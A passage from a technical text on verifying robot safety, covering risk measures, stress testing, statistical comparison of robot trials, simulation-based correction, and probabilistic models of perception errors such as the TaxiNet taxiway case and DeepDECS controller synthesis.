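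- *robustness* is the probability of completing the mission, given that the robot has reached the highest risk level short of a crash;
- *detection* measures how soon the robot first reaches that level;
- *recovery* measures how long it then takes to return to negligible risk.

PRISM could not compute recovery, so the experiments cover the other four properties. The results changed little once the model contained 300 runs. Early in training, the robot scored well on safety but never reached its goal, because it had learned to avoid crashes by moving cautiously. Further training made resilience and detection steadier but did not improve them. Dong and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to a reward that did not include either property.

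Adding more noise to the sensor readings lowered safety and robustness, as expected, but raised the scores for resilience and detection. Those two scores are misleading on their own because both can rise when the robot performs worse. Resilience counts only successful missions, so the worst runs are left out when they end in a crash. Detection rises when the robot gets into serious danger sooner, on the reasoning that danger is then easier to notice.

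The chain also assumes that the future depends only on the present risk level. A robot 1.5 metres from a wall may be driving towards it or away from it, and the model gives both the same probability of a crash. Adding the direction of travel to the states would help, but each state would then have fewer recorded transitions.

### Measuring the worst runs

*Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) gives each run a margin. For a car in a corridor, the margin is the car's smallest distance from the forbidden zone along the walls, and it is negative if the car entered the zone. Unlike a crash rate, the margin distinguishes a run that misses the wall by a centimetre from one that misses it by a metre. The cost of a run is its margin with the sign reversed, so a higher cost means a worse run.

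Two measures describe the worst runs. The *value-at-risk* at level 0.9 is the cost that 90% of runs do not exceed. The *conditional value-at-risk* at the same level is the average cost of the worst 10%. Suppose a robot drives through a door frame, and the cost is the negative of its clearance in centimetres. Policy A clears the frame by 20 centimetres in 90 of 100 runs and by 5 in the other ten. Policy B clears it by 30 centimetres in 92 runs and collides in the other eight, with a clearance of −10. B has the larger average clearance and the better value-at-risk (−30 against −20). But its conditional value-at-risk is worse (+2 against −5) because this measure includes how bad the eight collisions were.

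Cleaveland and colleagues trained six neural network controllers to steer a simulated model racing car around a corner using 21 laser rays. They ran each controller 50,000 times with each of three sensor models. The first was nearly ideal. The second gave falsely long readings for five rays, as if they had bounced off shiny surfaces. The third was a network trained to imitate readings from a real car. The table shows three of the six controllers, with 95% upper bounds at level 0.9.

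| Controller | Value-at-risk, ideal sensor | Value-at-risk, false readings | Conditional value-at-risk, false readings | Value-at-risk, imitated real sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.091 | 0.111 | 0.152 | 0.122 |
| 4 | −0.091 | 0.026 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| 6 | −0.050 | 0.030 | 0.078 | 0.055 |

With the ideal sensor, all six controllers looked safe and controller 1 looked best. With the imitated sensor, all six were unsafe and controller 1 had the highest value-at-risk. Controller 4 had the lowest value-at-risk with false readings, but its worst runs were worse than those of controller 6, and it did much worse with the imitated sensor. In this case, the average of the worst runs was a better guide than value-at-risk to performance with the imitated sensor.

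The paper also proves that if two systems' paths never differ by more than Δ, their risks differ by at most Δ. A related version uses the risk of the difference. For controller 6 with the imitated sensor, this version gives an upper bound of 0.81, about 15 times the direct estimate of 0.055. The bound is correct but too loose to establish that a controller is safe.

In a second study, Cleaveland and colleagues tested controllers for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The controllers that were riskier in a simple model were also riskier in a detailed simulator. This agreement is encouraging, but it has less statistical support than the figures for the car, because they ran the detailed simulator only 300 times per controller. Their formula for value-at-risk needs about 900 runs to give any upper bound at level 0.9 with 95% confidence.

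### Searching for likely failures

Random runs are an inefficient way to find rare crashes. In *adaptive stress testing*, a second learning program controls the disturbances, such as sensor noise or pedestrian movements. It receives a reward when the robot fails and a penalty for every improbable disturbance, so it learns to find the robot's most likely failures.

Suppose one crash in a ten-step run on a slippery racetrack requires the action to fail at three particular steps and work at the other seven. If the action fails with probability 0.2, the probability of this sequence is 0.2³ × 0.8⁷, or 0.17%. Another crash requires a failure at only one particular step, and its probability is 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or 2.7%. The search should prefer the second crash, which is 16 times as likely. The 2.7% covers only that one sequence, so the total crash probability may be much higher.

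Some searches look for the worst case, regardless of how likely it is. Dong and colleagues describe earlier work in which Behzadan and a co-author trained an opponent to cause collisions and used it to compare two collision-avoidance systems by the number of collisions and the time until the first one. Like the searches over images, this method does not give a failure rate for ordinary use.

*Predictive red-teaming* looks for a policy's weaknesses without running it, by predicting from a changed scene whether the policy would succeed there. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, report that the method's rankings of conditions have correlated strongly with real performance. The method is therefore useful for deciding which conditions to test first on the robot.

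### Trials on real robots

Real trials are slow because someone has to put the objects back and record the result each time. Badithela and colleagues note that most studies report success rates from only 20 to 40 trials. With so few trials, even a perfect record is weak evidence. According to *Physical AI* (2026), 20 successes in 20 trials give a lower 95% bound of 83.2% on the success rate.

Suppose a new door-opening policy succeeds in 45 of 50 trials and the old one in 40 of 50. The 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals are 78% to 97% for the new policy and 66% to 90% for the old one, so they overlap widely. If both policies had a true success rate of 85%, about one comparison in five would still show a gap of five or more successes.

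However, intervals can overlap even when there is good evidence that the policies differ. With 46 and 37 successes, the intervals also overlap, but two equally good policies would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. A comparison of two policies should therefore test the difference directly.

Adding trials reduces the uncertainty in a measured success rate only slowly. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that it takes about 100 real trials to know a success rate to within ten percentage points in the worst case. It also finds that large evaluations often don't report the uncertainty. RoboArena, which compares policies at seven institutions over thousands of trials, reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials for each policy. Samples are also small in robot navigation. OpenGuide succeeded in 26 of 48 real searches, which gives an interval of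 about 39% to 69% for its success rate.

### When to stop testing

An evaluator who sees a promising but inconclusive result will want to add more trials. With an ordinary significance test, this makes false conclusions more likely. An evaluator who tests at the 5% level five times as the data arrive has about a 14% chance of finding a difference between two equally good policies.

*Sequential tests* allow repeated checks by dividing the permitted error among them. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called STEP for small numbers of robot trials. The evaluator first chooses the permitted error and the largest number of trials they can run. After each pair of trials, one per policy, the evaluator applies a rule that uses the two success counts and the number of trials so far to determine whether to continue or declare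 one policy better. If the trials run out first, the test is inconclusive.

The table shows how many trials STEP needed for each policy. The first three tasks used real robots with a permitted error of 5%, while the other three used a simulator with a permitted error of 1%.

| Task | Success rates | Trials available per policy | Trials until a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel, early and late in training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
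| Clean up a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Put a carrot on a plate, Octo and OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
| Put a spoon on a towel | 8.4% and 38.6% | 500 | 36 |
| Put an aubergine in a basket | 40.0% and 56.4% | 500 | 131 |
| Stack cubes | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

Octo and OpenVLA are *vision-language-action models*, policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. After 100 trials each, the eight-point gap between them was still inconclusive. This "no decision" result does not mean that the two are equally good. Snyder and colleagues estimate that confirming the gap would require allowing up to about 500 trials per policy, at least ten times the usual number.

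Scoring partial success can save more trials because it distinguishes a robot that grasps the carrot and drops it from one that never reaches it. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to partial-success scores. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a sequential test on graded scores that reduced real trials by about 45%. It also cites a performance gap that took 80 success-or-failure trials to establish, but 18 with a continuous score. For a safety claim, the evaluator should still count collisions separately, since a good average score can hide them.

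All these tests assume that trials are independent and drawn from the conditions of interest. The towel policy's 50 trials used five starting positions, ten times each, so they provide little evidence about a sixth position. For unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* likewise treats the number of objects, not the number of attempts, as the sample size. By that standard, the 105 trials in *Video2DoorTraversal* are a sample of three doors. Trials can also affect each other. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of simulated factory tasks, each job starts from the state the previous one left, so the paper advises treating a whole run as one observation unless the analysis accounts for the dependence.

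### Using simulation to save real trials

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight, but the success rates it gives may be wrong, by different amounts for different policies. Running more trials does not correct any such bias. In experiments with *AutoEval* (2025), a system that tests real robots automatically, the policies sometimes ranked differently in simulation than on the real robots.

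Badithela and colleagues correct the bias with a small number of *paired trials*, in which the robot and the simulator attempt the same task. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score),

where the first average comes from many additional simulations and the second from the pairs. Suppose the simulator gives an average score of 0.80 over 700 objects. On 60 other objects, the real robot averages 0.70 and the simulator 0.78. The corrected estimate is 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72. The confidence interval has to allow for uncertainty in both averages.

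They tested this on a robot arm with a policy that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and had it pick up about 120 other objects. With 60 paired objects and 700 additional simulations, the 90% interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.160. Reaching that width took over 25% fewer real trials than it would have without simulation. Each object's real score was the average of five attempts, so the 60 objects still took 300 runs on the robot.

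The saving in real trials depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. In the tomato experiment, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. For π0, a general-purpose policy further trained on seven objects, the correlation was 0.59 with four starting positions, and the method saved over 20% of real trials. Without the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method saved no real trials. Running more simulations does not reduce the uncertainty in the correction, so with four positions the interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000 simulations.

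The guarantee also requires the additional simulated objects to come from the same distribution as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues had to take theirs from a separate online collection and remove unsuitable shapes, because no large set of real objects with matching computer models exists. Building the simulated scenes is also slow. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) instead uses a network that predicts the next camera images from the robot's actions, so the policy acts on predicted images. Such a network can predict events that would not happen, so it needs paired real trials as much as a conventional simulator does. An evaluator can use the first few dozen pairs to check whether the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores. If they do not, the remaining budget is better used for real trials.

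## Putting measured perception errors into a model of the whole robot

The doorway chain contained one perception error, a closed door reported as open. A vehicle that steers by camera acts on a new report at every step, and each report can be wrong in several ways, so its model needs a table of error rates.

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) built such a model for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A camera on the aircraft photographs the taxiway, and a neural network called TaxiNet estimates from the picture how many metres the aircraft is from the centre line and how many degrees its heading is off. A controller uses both estimates to keep the aircraft near the centre line.

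TaxiNet has 24 layers, and each input picture contains 216,000 numbers. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore replaced the camera and the network in their model with a table of probabilities.

### The perception model

They first sorted positions and headings into a few classes. The position can be far left, left, centred, right or far right, and the heading can be left, straight or right. Boeing supplied 11,108 test images for which the true position and heading were known. The *perception model* gives the probability that the network reports state ŝ when the true state is s:

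a(s, ŝ) = (images of state s that the network reports as ŝ) / (all images of state s).

These are the counts for heading, with the probabilities in brackets:

| True heading | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 (0.957) | 91 (0.043) | 0 (0) |
| Straight | 2,139 (0.304) | 4,748 (0.675) | 148 (0.021) |
| Right | 211 (0.107) | 744 (0.377) | 1,017 (0.516) |

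The position has its own table:

| True position | Images | Reported far left | Left | Centred | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 0.254 | 0.364 | 0.382 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 2,693 | 0.004 | 0.368 | 0.627 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Centred | 4,084 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.842 | 0.148 | 0 |
| Right | 3,304 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.339 | 0.658 | 0.002 |
| Far right | 629 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.404 | 0.356 |

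The size of these tables depends on the number of classes, not the size of the network. Building them requires only the network's outputs, and most developers already count errors this way.

TaxiNet reports the right position class for 62% of the images and the right heading class for 70%. It does best when the aircraft is on the centre line, probably because most of its training images came from aircraft following the line. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that it does not confuse positions on the left with positions on the right, and their table contains only eight such errors. It confuses left and right more often for heading. Of the 1,972 images in which the aircraft points right, it reports 211 as pointing left.

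### Adding the controller and the dynamics

The controller in the model has three commands:

| Reported position | Heading left | Heading straight | Heading right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or far left | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| Centred | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right or far right | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

The dynamics are equally simple. If an aircraft that points straight along the taxiway turns right, it moves one position class to the right and its heading becomes "right". If it then goes straight, it moves another class to the right. If it turns left instead, its heading becomes "straight" and its position class stays the same. The same rules apply with left and right swapped.

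Let π(ŝ) be the command for report ŝ, and f(s, u) the next state after command u. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is then

P(s, s′) = the sum of a(s, ŝ) over all reports ŝ for which f(s, π(ŝ)) = s′.

The probability of moving from s to s′ is the sum of the probabilities of all reports that would take the aircraft from s to s′. The resulting Markov chain has 15 combinations of position and heading, plus error states. The decision-maker here is a table with nine entries, but a larger one, such as a BDI agent's program exported to PRISM, could be included in the model in the same way.

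Boeing named two safety requirements. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, because any further would take it off the taxiway, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the centre line's direction, because it would otherwise be hard to manoeuvre. PRISM calculates the probability that the aircraft breaks each requirement within a given number of steps.

### Two control steps by hand

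The aircraft starts on the centre line and points straight ahead, so the right command is "go straight". The controller wrongly turns right in two cases:

- TaxiNet reports "centred" and "heading left", with probability 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256.
- TaxiNet reports "left", with a heading of "straight" or "left", with probability 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.010.

The total is 0.266. The aircraft is now right of the line and points right. A left turn would correct the heading, but in this model another right turn breaks the 35-degree limit. The same two cases lead to a right turn, now with the probabilities for the new state:

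0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.377 + 0.107) = 0.037.

The probability of two wrong right turns in a row is therefore 0.266 × 0.037, or about 0.98%.

Two wrong left turns are far less likely. The first has a probability of 0.121, but the second only about 0.00004, because TaxiNet almost never misreads a left heading. Nearly all the risk in these two steps comes from two entries in the heading table, "straight" reported as "left" and "right" reported as "left". To reduce that risk, a developer should collect more training images of those situations.

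By contrast, the lowest accuracy in the tables matters less than it seems. TaxiNet classifies only 25% of the far-left images correctly, but it classifies another 36% as "left", and the controller gives the same commands for "left" and "far left". Only the 38% that it classifies as "centred" can change the command.

### A guard that rejects doubtful images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard, a check that rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. To build it, they ran TaxiNet on a separate set of 5,554 images and recorded the neuron outputs from three of its last layers. They then used a decision-tree program to find patterns in these outputs that occurred only when TaxiNet was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One such pattern, with eight conditions on individual neurons, matched 755 images.

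The guard rejects any image that matches one of the selected patterns. Of the 11,108 test images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed. On these, TaxiNet's accuracy was 66% for position and 76% for heading. The share of right headings that it reported as left fell from 10.7% to 4.8%.

If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another. After ten rejections in a row, it switches to a safe state, for example by stopping.

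The table for the guarded system contains a small error. The counts for a centred aircraft add up to 3,275, but the stated total is 3,185. The printed probabilities fit the stated total, so two digits in one of the counts are probably swapped. With the printed probabilities, the first wrong right turn has a probability of

0.909 × 0.250 + 0.010 × (0.727 + 0.250) = 0.237,

and the second has a probability of

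0.369 × 0.048 + 0.001 × (0.320 + 0.048) = 0.018.

The probability of breaking the heading limit within two steps is then about 0.43%, less than half the figure without the guard.

An aircraft needs at least three steps to leave the taxiway. The most likely sequence is a wrong right turn followed by two commands to go straight. The table below gives results calculated from the published model for short and long runs.

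| Event | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Heading limit broken within 2 steps | 0.98% | 0.43% |
| Off the taxiway within 3 steps | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Heading limit broken within 29 steps | about 25% | about 13% |
| Off the taxiway within 29 steps | about 21% | about 14% |

On a laptop, PRISM took less than a tenth of a second to do the calculation for a run of this length. A second tool, which puts confidence intervals around the results, could not complete more than three steps in two hours.

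The guard looks slightly better in the model than it would on a real taxiway. In the model, the aircraft does not move while the system takes another image, so rejecting an image has no drawback. Each new image also has the same 17.9% chance of rejection, regardless of the last result, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But if low sun shines into the camera, the guard may reject all ten images for the same reason. If that happened at only one step in 1,000, the system would give up about 30,000 times as often as the model predicts.

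### What the TaxiNet model simplifies

These figures, including failure in almost half of all 29-step runs, do not predict how often a real aircraft would fail. The model's classes are very coarse. It has a single state for all headings to the right, so any further right turn breaks the 35-degree limit, even if the aircraft was pointing only slightly to the right. A real controller would steer in smaller amounts and have more chances to correct a mistake. A step in the model also has no fixed length in seconds, so nobody can convert the results into a failure rate per hour. The comparison between the two versions is more informative than either figure alone, since both use the same controller and dynamics. Păsăreanu and colleagues plan to use finer classes and to check the model against hardware simulations.

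The model also treats errors in position and heading as independent, but a shadow across the centre line might cause both at once. The two tables do not show how often this happens. Depending on how the errors coincide, the probability of the first wrong right turn could be between 16% and 31%, compared with 26.6% if they are independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that counting the errors for each combination of position and heading would solve this. The table would then have 15 rows and 15 columns, and some combinations might have few images.

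Successive images cause a similar problem. The chain draws a new report at every step using only the aircraft's present state, but the next image shows almost the same piece of taxiway in the same light. If TaxiNet always repeated a wrong report of "heading left" at the next step, the second wrong turn would have a probability of 0.34 instead of 0.037, and the aircraft would break the heading limit within two steps about 9% of the time. As with the people walking towards the robot, testers would need recorded sequences to find out whether errors repeat in this way.

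Finally, Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are a representative sample and that the mix of images does not change over time. If most of the images came from dry days, the probabilities mainly describe perception in dry weather. The later paper *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses a separate perception model for each environment condition.

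Some systems also need a different kind of table. TaxiNet always gives one position and one heading, whereas an object detector may report several objects or none, and its errors depend on how far away the objects are. Mitra and colleagues describe a table for detectors that counts errors separately for each range of distances, and researchers have used it to model a car approaching a pedestrian. For the earlier example of a robot that must stop for people, this table would separate the harmless misses beyond 10 metres from the dangerous ones.

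### Choosing a decision-maker to suit the errors

The TaxiNet study calculated how often the aircraft would fail with a fixed controller. The same kind of model can also help design a better controller. For example, TaxiNet reports "heading left" for 30% of the images in which the aircraft points straight ahead, so a controller that waited for a second such report before turning might do better.

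Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, automate this kind of design with a method called DeepDECS. An engineer supplies a trained network, a representative set of labelled test data, a list of requirements and a Markov chain of the robot. The chain assumes perfect perception and leaves the controller's choices open. DeepDECS then works in three stages:

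1. It runs one or more checks on every test input and sorts the inputs by the results. One check gives two groups (pass and fail), two checks give up to four, and n checks give up to 2ⁿ. It makes a separate confusion matrix for each group.
2. It adds the network's errors to the Markov chain. The chain still keeps track of the true state, because collisions depend on it, but the controller's choices may depend only on the network's report and the results of the checks.
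3. It searches for good controllers. A probabilistic model checker evaluates each candidate, and DeepDECS discards those that break a requirement. From the rest, it keeps the *Pareto-optimal* ones, which no other candidate can beat on one goal without doing worse on another.

Calinescu and colleagues used two checks. One requires the network's confidence score, after a correction that makes it more realistic, to be at least 0.8. The other requires a local robustness proof for the input. Both checks also have to run while the robot is operating, so they must be fast.

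### A robot that decides when to wait

The main example is a robot that travels between waypoints while another vehicle moves around nearby. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to drive on or to wait and look again. The network's inputs are five numbers that describe the other vehicle's position and movement, rather than images.

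The journal version, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, gives the counts for the confidence check:

| True situation | Check | Reported "collision course" | Reported "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | Passed | 2,302 | 180 |
| Collision course | Failed | 2,786 | 353 |
| Clear | Passed | 1,266 | 25,095 |
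| Clear | Failed | 8,447 | 8,571 |

Of the reports of "clear" that pass the check, 0.7% are wrong, compared with 4% of those that fail.

The probabilities for the model come from dividing each count by the total for its true situation. For example, the probability that a robot on a collision course gets a report of "clear" that passes the check is 180 / 5,621, or 3.2%. The paper's worked example instead divides by the total for each group, which does not match its formula and makes the probabilities for each true situation add up to two.

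A simple calculation shows what the controller gains. In the model, another vehicle is nearby with probability 0.8, and if so, the robot is on a collision course with probability 0.25. A trip to the next waypoint takes 9.95 seconds, each wait adds 5 seconds and a collision adds 2.57 seconds. Each new look is independent of the last. Four possible rules then give these results:

| Rule | Collision probability | Average waits | Average time |
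|---|---|---|---|
| Never wait | 20% | 0 | 10.5 s |
| Wait if the report is "collision course" | 2.8% | 0.46 | 12.3 s |
| Also wait if the check fails | 1.2% | 0.81 | 14.0 s |
| Ignore the check, and also wait after 83% of "clear" reports | 1.2% | 2.5 | 22.6 s |

The last two rules are equally safe, but the one that uses the check is more than eight seconds faster. Without the check, the robot cannot tell reliable reports of "clear" from doubtful ones, so it has to wait after most of them.

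DeepDECS found such rules by trying waiting probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. With one check, the controller has four of these probabilities, one for each combination of report and check result, which gives 11⁴ = 14,641 candidates. The journey had to be collision-free with a probability of at least 0.9 (0.75 in the 2022 version), and DeepDECS searched for the best trade-offs between safety and time. The search took less than an hour on a laptop.

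### Results for the robot and for a car driver

Calinescu and colleagues' other example is a system for a partly automated car, whose driver must be ready to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, using measurements such as eye movement and heart rate. The controller chooses a combination of lights, sounds and vibrations to alert the driver. More alerts lower the risk but annoy the driver, so the requirements limit both risk and annoyance over a 45-minute trip. The data came from people in a driving simulator. There were too many possible controllers to try them all, so a genetic algorithm ran for five hours on five processors to search for good ones.

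To measure how much the checks helped, Calinescu and colleagues compared the best trade-offs for each set of checks with those under perfect perception. The table shows the average distance between the two in the 2022 version. Smaller distances are better, and the two columns use different scales.

| Checks used | Robot | Driver alerts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 300 |
| Confidence only | 0.14 | 48 |
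| Robustness only | 0.13 | 78 |
| Both | 0.11 | 41 |

Most of the improvement came from the first check. The robustness check was slightly more useful for the robot, but the confidence check was clearly better for the driver alerts. The confidence check alone took 0.2 milliseconds per prediction, while both together took up to 110 milliseconds. Even 110 milliseconds is fast enough for the driver alerts, because the United Nations regulation that inspired this example gives the system 30 seconds to establish that a driver has become unavailable. It might be too slow for a robot that must react to every camera image.

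The journal version also tested what happens if the designer assumes that the network is always right. The robot's network correctly recognises 91% of collision courses but only 78% of clear situations, so it raises many false alarms. A designer who takes every alarm as real will overestimate how common collision courses are. Only two of the controllers designed this way appeared to meet the robot's safety requirement, and their predicted and actual performance differed. In the driver example, none appeared to meet both limits.

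To check the model of the robot, Calinescu and colleagues ran each selected controller in a simulator on 100 journeys of 100 waypoints, 100 of 1,000 and 100 of 10,000. The longer the journeys, the closer the average results came to the model's predictions. This is good evidence that the model describes the simulator correctly. But the same simulator had produced the data for training and testing the network, so the comparison cannot show how the robot would perform in a real warehouse.

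### What the guarantee depends on

Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse, because the new controller can always ignore the check's result. Even a check that is always wrong is useful, because the controller can do the opposite of what it suggests. They compare such a check to a weather forecast that predicts sunshine on every rainy day. People who use the forecast regularly soon learn from it when to take an umbrella.

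The proof assumes the probabilities in the model are exact, but they are estimated from a limited number of tests, and every check divides the test data into smaller groups. Three checks can produce eight groups for each true situation, and some of these may contain only a few examples. The estimates for those groups will be poor, and the controller may rely on a difference that is due to chance.

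The search makes this problem worse because, among thousands of candidates, it tends to pick those that happen to look better because of errors in the estimates. The same thing happens when keeping the best of 20 networks tested on the same images. The remedy is again to collect new test data, and then use it to recalculate the chosen controller's failure probability. The size of the robot's test set is also unclear. The worked example mentions 49,000 samples, but the description of the experiment implies about 4,000.

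Calinescu and colleagues call their controllers "correct-by-construction", but the guarantee applies only if the test data represent the conditions in which the robot works. In their example, an outdoor vision system trained in summer has to work in snow. Its error rates will change, so the controller may no longer meet its requirements. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) therefore extends DeepDECS so that the robot can update its network during operation, measure the new errors and switch to a new controller. The robot still needs labelled data from the new conditions to do this.

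## Uncertain estimates and changing conditions

Every probability in a perception model comes from counting, and a different set of images would give slightly different counts. For example, TaxiNet classified 10.7% of right headings as left, but the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for that rate runs from about 9% to 12%. The counts also describe only the conditions in which the images were taken. More images of the same kind would narrow the interval, but they would not show how TaxiNet performs in snow.

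### From counts to an interval for the whole system

Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to calculate how uncertain the aircraft's failure probability is, given the uncertainty in each entry in the table. FACT needs four inputs: a Markov chain with a symbol in place of each estimated probability, a property to check, a permitted error (5% for 95% confidence) and the observed counts. It first derives a formula for the probability of the property in terms of the symbols. It then calculates intervals for all the symbols together and searches within them for the formula's lowest and highest values.

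The doorway chain is small enough to do this by hand. If p is the probability per look that the robot drives into a closed door, and q the probability that it passes, the collision probability is p / (p + q). Suppose the original 2% and 30% came from 1,000 recorded looks. For both intervals to be right with 95% confidence, each needs a confidence level of 97.5%, which gives about 1.1% to 3.2% for p and 27% to 33% for q. The collision probability is highest when p is at its upper limit and q at its lower limit, and lowest in the opposite case. It therefore lies between about 3% and 11%, compared with the single estimate of 6.25%.

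The TaxiNet model without the run-time guard has 17 unknown probabilities instead of two, and its formula grows with every control step. Within two hours, FACT could not get past a horizon of 4, which corresponds to three control steps, the fewest in which the aircraft can leave the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues considered a newer, potentially faster tool but found it not yet mature enough for their models.

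At this horizon, FACT gave narrower intervals for the aircraft with the guard than for the one without. This comparison may not be reliable, because the published FACT model of the unguarded aircraft appears to swap two counts. For a centred aircraft, it counts the 604 reports of "right" as "left" and the 40 reports of "left" as "right". This raises the probability of the first mistaken right turn from 27% to 40%. The ordinary PRISM model has the counts in the correct order.

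### Errors that no test image showed

TaxiNet did not output "right" for any of the 2,101 images in which the aircraft pointed left. FACT should treat the probability of this error as unknown, with an observed count of zero. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead removed all errors that were never observed from the model, because including them made the analysis much slower. In one comparison, FACT took 141 seconds with these errors and 6 seconds without them. The researchers report that the intervals hardly differed.

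With no errors in 2,101 images, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.14%, by the 95% bound used for any component that passes all its tests. The probability of two wrong left turns in a row would then be about 0.011% instead of 0.0005%. This more than 20-fold increase barely matters here, because two wrong right turns have a probability of 0.98%.

Leaving an error out of the model because testing did not reveal it is dangerous when that error is the only way the robot can fail. The adapted door detector made no errors on 40 pictures, so the calculated probability of collision was exactly zero.

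### Interval Markov models

An *interval Markov chain* gives a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability instead of a single value. The model checker then finds the highest and lowest probability of failure that the bounds allow.

Suppose a robot drives through a long doorway and is either in the middle or near the frame. The invented bounds for each step are:

| From | To the middle | To near the frame | To a collision |
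|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 85–95% | 5–15% | 0 |
| Near the frame | 50–65% | 30–50% | 1–3% |

To find the worst case for a robot near the frame, the model checker starts with the lower bounds, which add up to 81%. It then distributes the remaining 19 percentage points, beginning with the most dangerous outcome. Two points raise the collision probability to its upper bound of 3%. The other 17 raise the probability of "near the frame" to 47%. This probability can't reach its upper bound of 50%, because the probabilities must add up to 100% and that of "middle" is at least 50%.

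The model checker repeats this for longer runs. In the worst case, a robot near the frame collides within one step with probability 3%, and within two steps with probability 0.03 + 0.47 × 0.03 = 4.4%. For a robot in the middle, the two-step figure is 0.15 × 0.03 = 0.45%. Within three steps, the robot near the frame therefore collides with probability

0.03 + 0.47 × 0.044 + 0.50 × 0.0045 = 5.3%.

Distributing the spare probability in the opposite order gives the best case, which is 1.5%.

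An *interval Markov decision process* also contains choices. These can represent a controller's options, or uncertainty about movement when the model's classes are coarse. In the TaxiNet model, an aircraft that points straight ahead and turns right always moves by one position class. An interval model can instead include, as choices, every class that the aircraft might reach from anywhere in its present class, and the model checker uses the most dangerous one.

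This calculation is much faster than FACT's because it proceeds step by step and needs no formula for the whole run, but it may give wider bounds. In FACT, the chance that TaxiNet mistakes "straight" for "left" is one unknown number throughout the run. An interval model checker can use a different value within the bounds for each position and each step, although no single network would behave that way.

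### Erring on the safe side with an object detector

Grouping continuous positions into classes causes another error. Suppose a detector finds an obstacle in 62% of images at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres. Over the whole range, it finds the obstacle about half the time. With enough images, the interval for this average becomes too narrow to contain either 62% or 38%. A car 40 metres away would then be less safe than the model predicts.

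Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, allow for both the limited number of images and the variation within a class. They build an interval model in three steps:

1. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. They calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection rate in each bin. To be 95% confident in all the intervals at once, they divide the permitted error of 5% by the number of bins. With 40 bins, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.875%.
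3. They fit a smooth S-shaped curve (*logistic regression*) to all the data and measure how much it rises or falls within each bin. They then extend the interval by that amount at both ends.

Bin width matters because wider bins contain more images but also more variation. The table shows three bins centred on 35 metres, for a detector whose detection rate falls from 62% to 38% between 30 and 40 metres. It assumes 100 images per metre, half of them with a detection, and uses a 95% interval for each bin for simplicity.

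| Bin width | Images | Interval for the average | Variation within the bin | Final interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1,000 | 47–53% | 24 points | 22–78% |
| 2 m | 200 | 43–57% | 5 points | 38–62% |
| 0.2 m | 20 | 27–73% | 0.5 points | 27–73% |

Of these three, the 2-metre bin gives the most useful result. Narrower bins also make the model larger and slower to check.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that uses the neural network YOLO11 to detect a stationary obstacle, a red Toyota Prius. The car brakes only when the network detects the Prius, and how hard it brakes depends on its distance and speed. To build the perception model, they drove the car towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second, which produced 181,000 data points. They then tested the braking system in another 500 runs that started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second.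 The car crashed in 330 of them, so the 95% interval for its crash probability is 62% to 70%.

The interval model's range included this measured result for every bin width the team tried. The simpler method, which uses a single detection rate for each bin, never included the true value. With confidence intervals but without the third step, the model was right only for narrow bins. The fitted curve alone also failed for narrow bins. It had worked almost perfectly in an earlier experiment, but that experiment used an artificial detector whose detection rate followed exactly this type of curve.

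The team prove that, at the chosen confidence level, the true probability of a safe run lies within the model's range if the fitted curve does not underestimate the variation within any bin. They say this assumption largely held in their experiments and leave its theoretical study to future work. An abrupt change would violate the assumption, for instance if the detector lost the obstacle at one particular distance.

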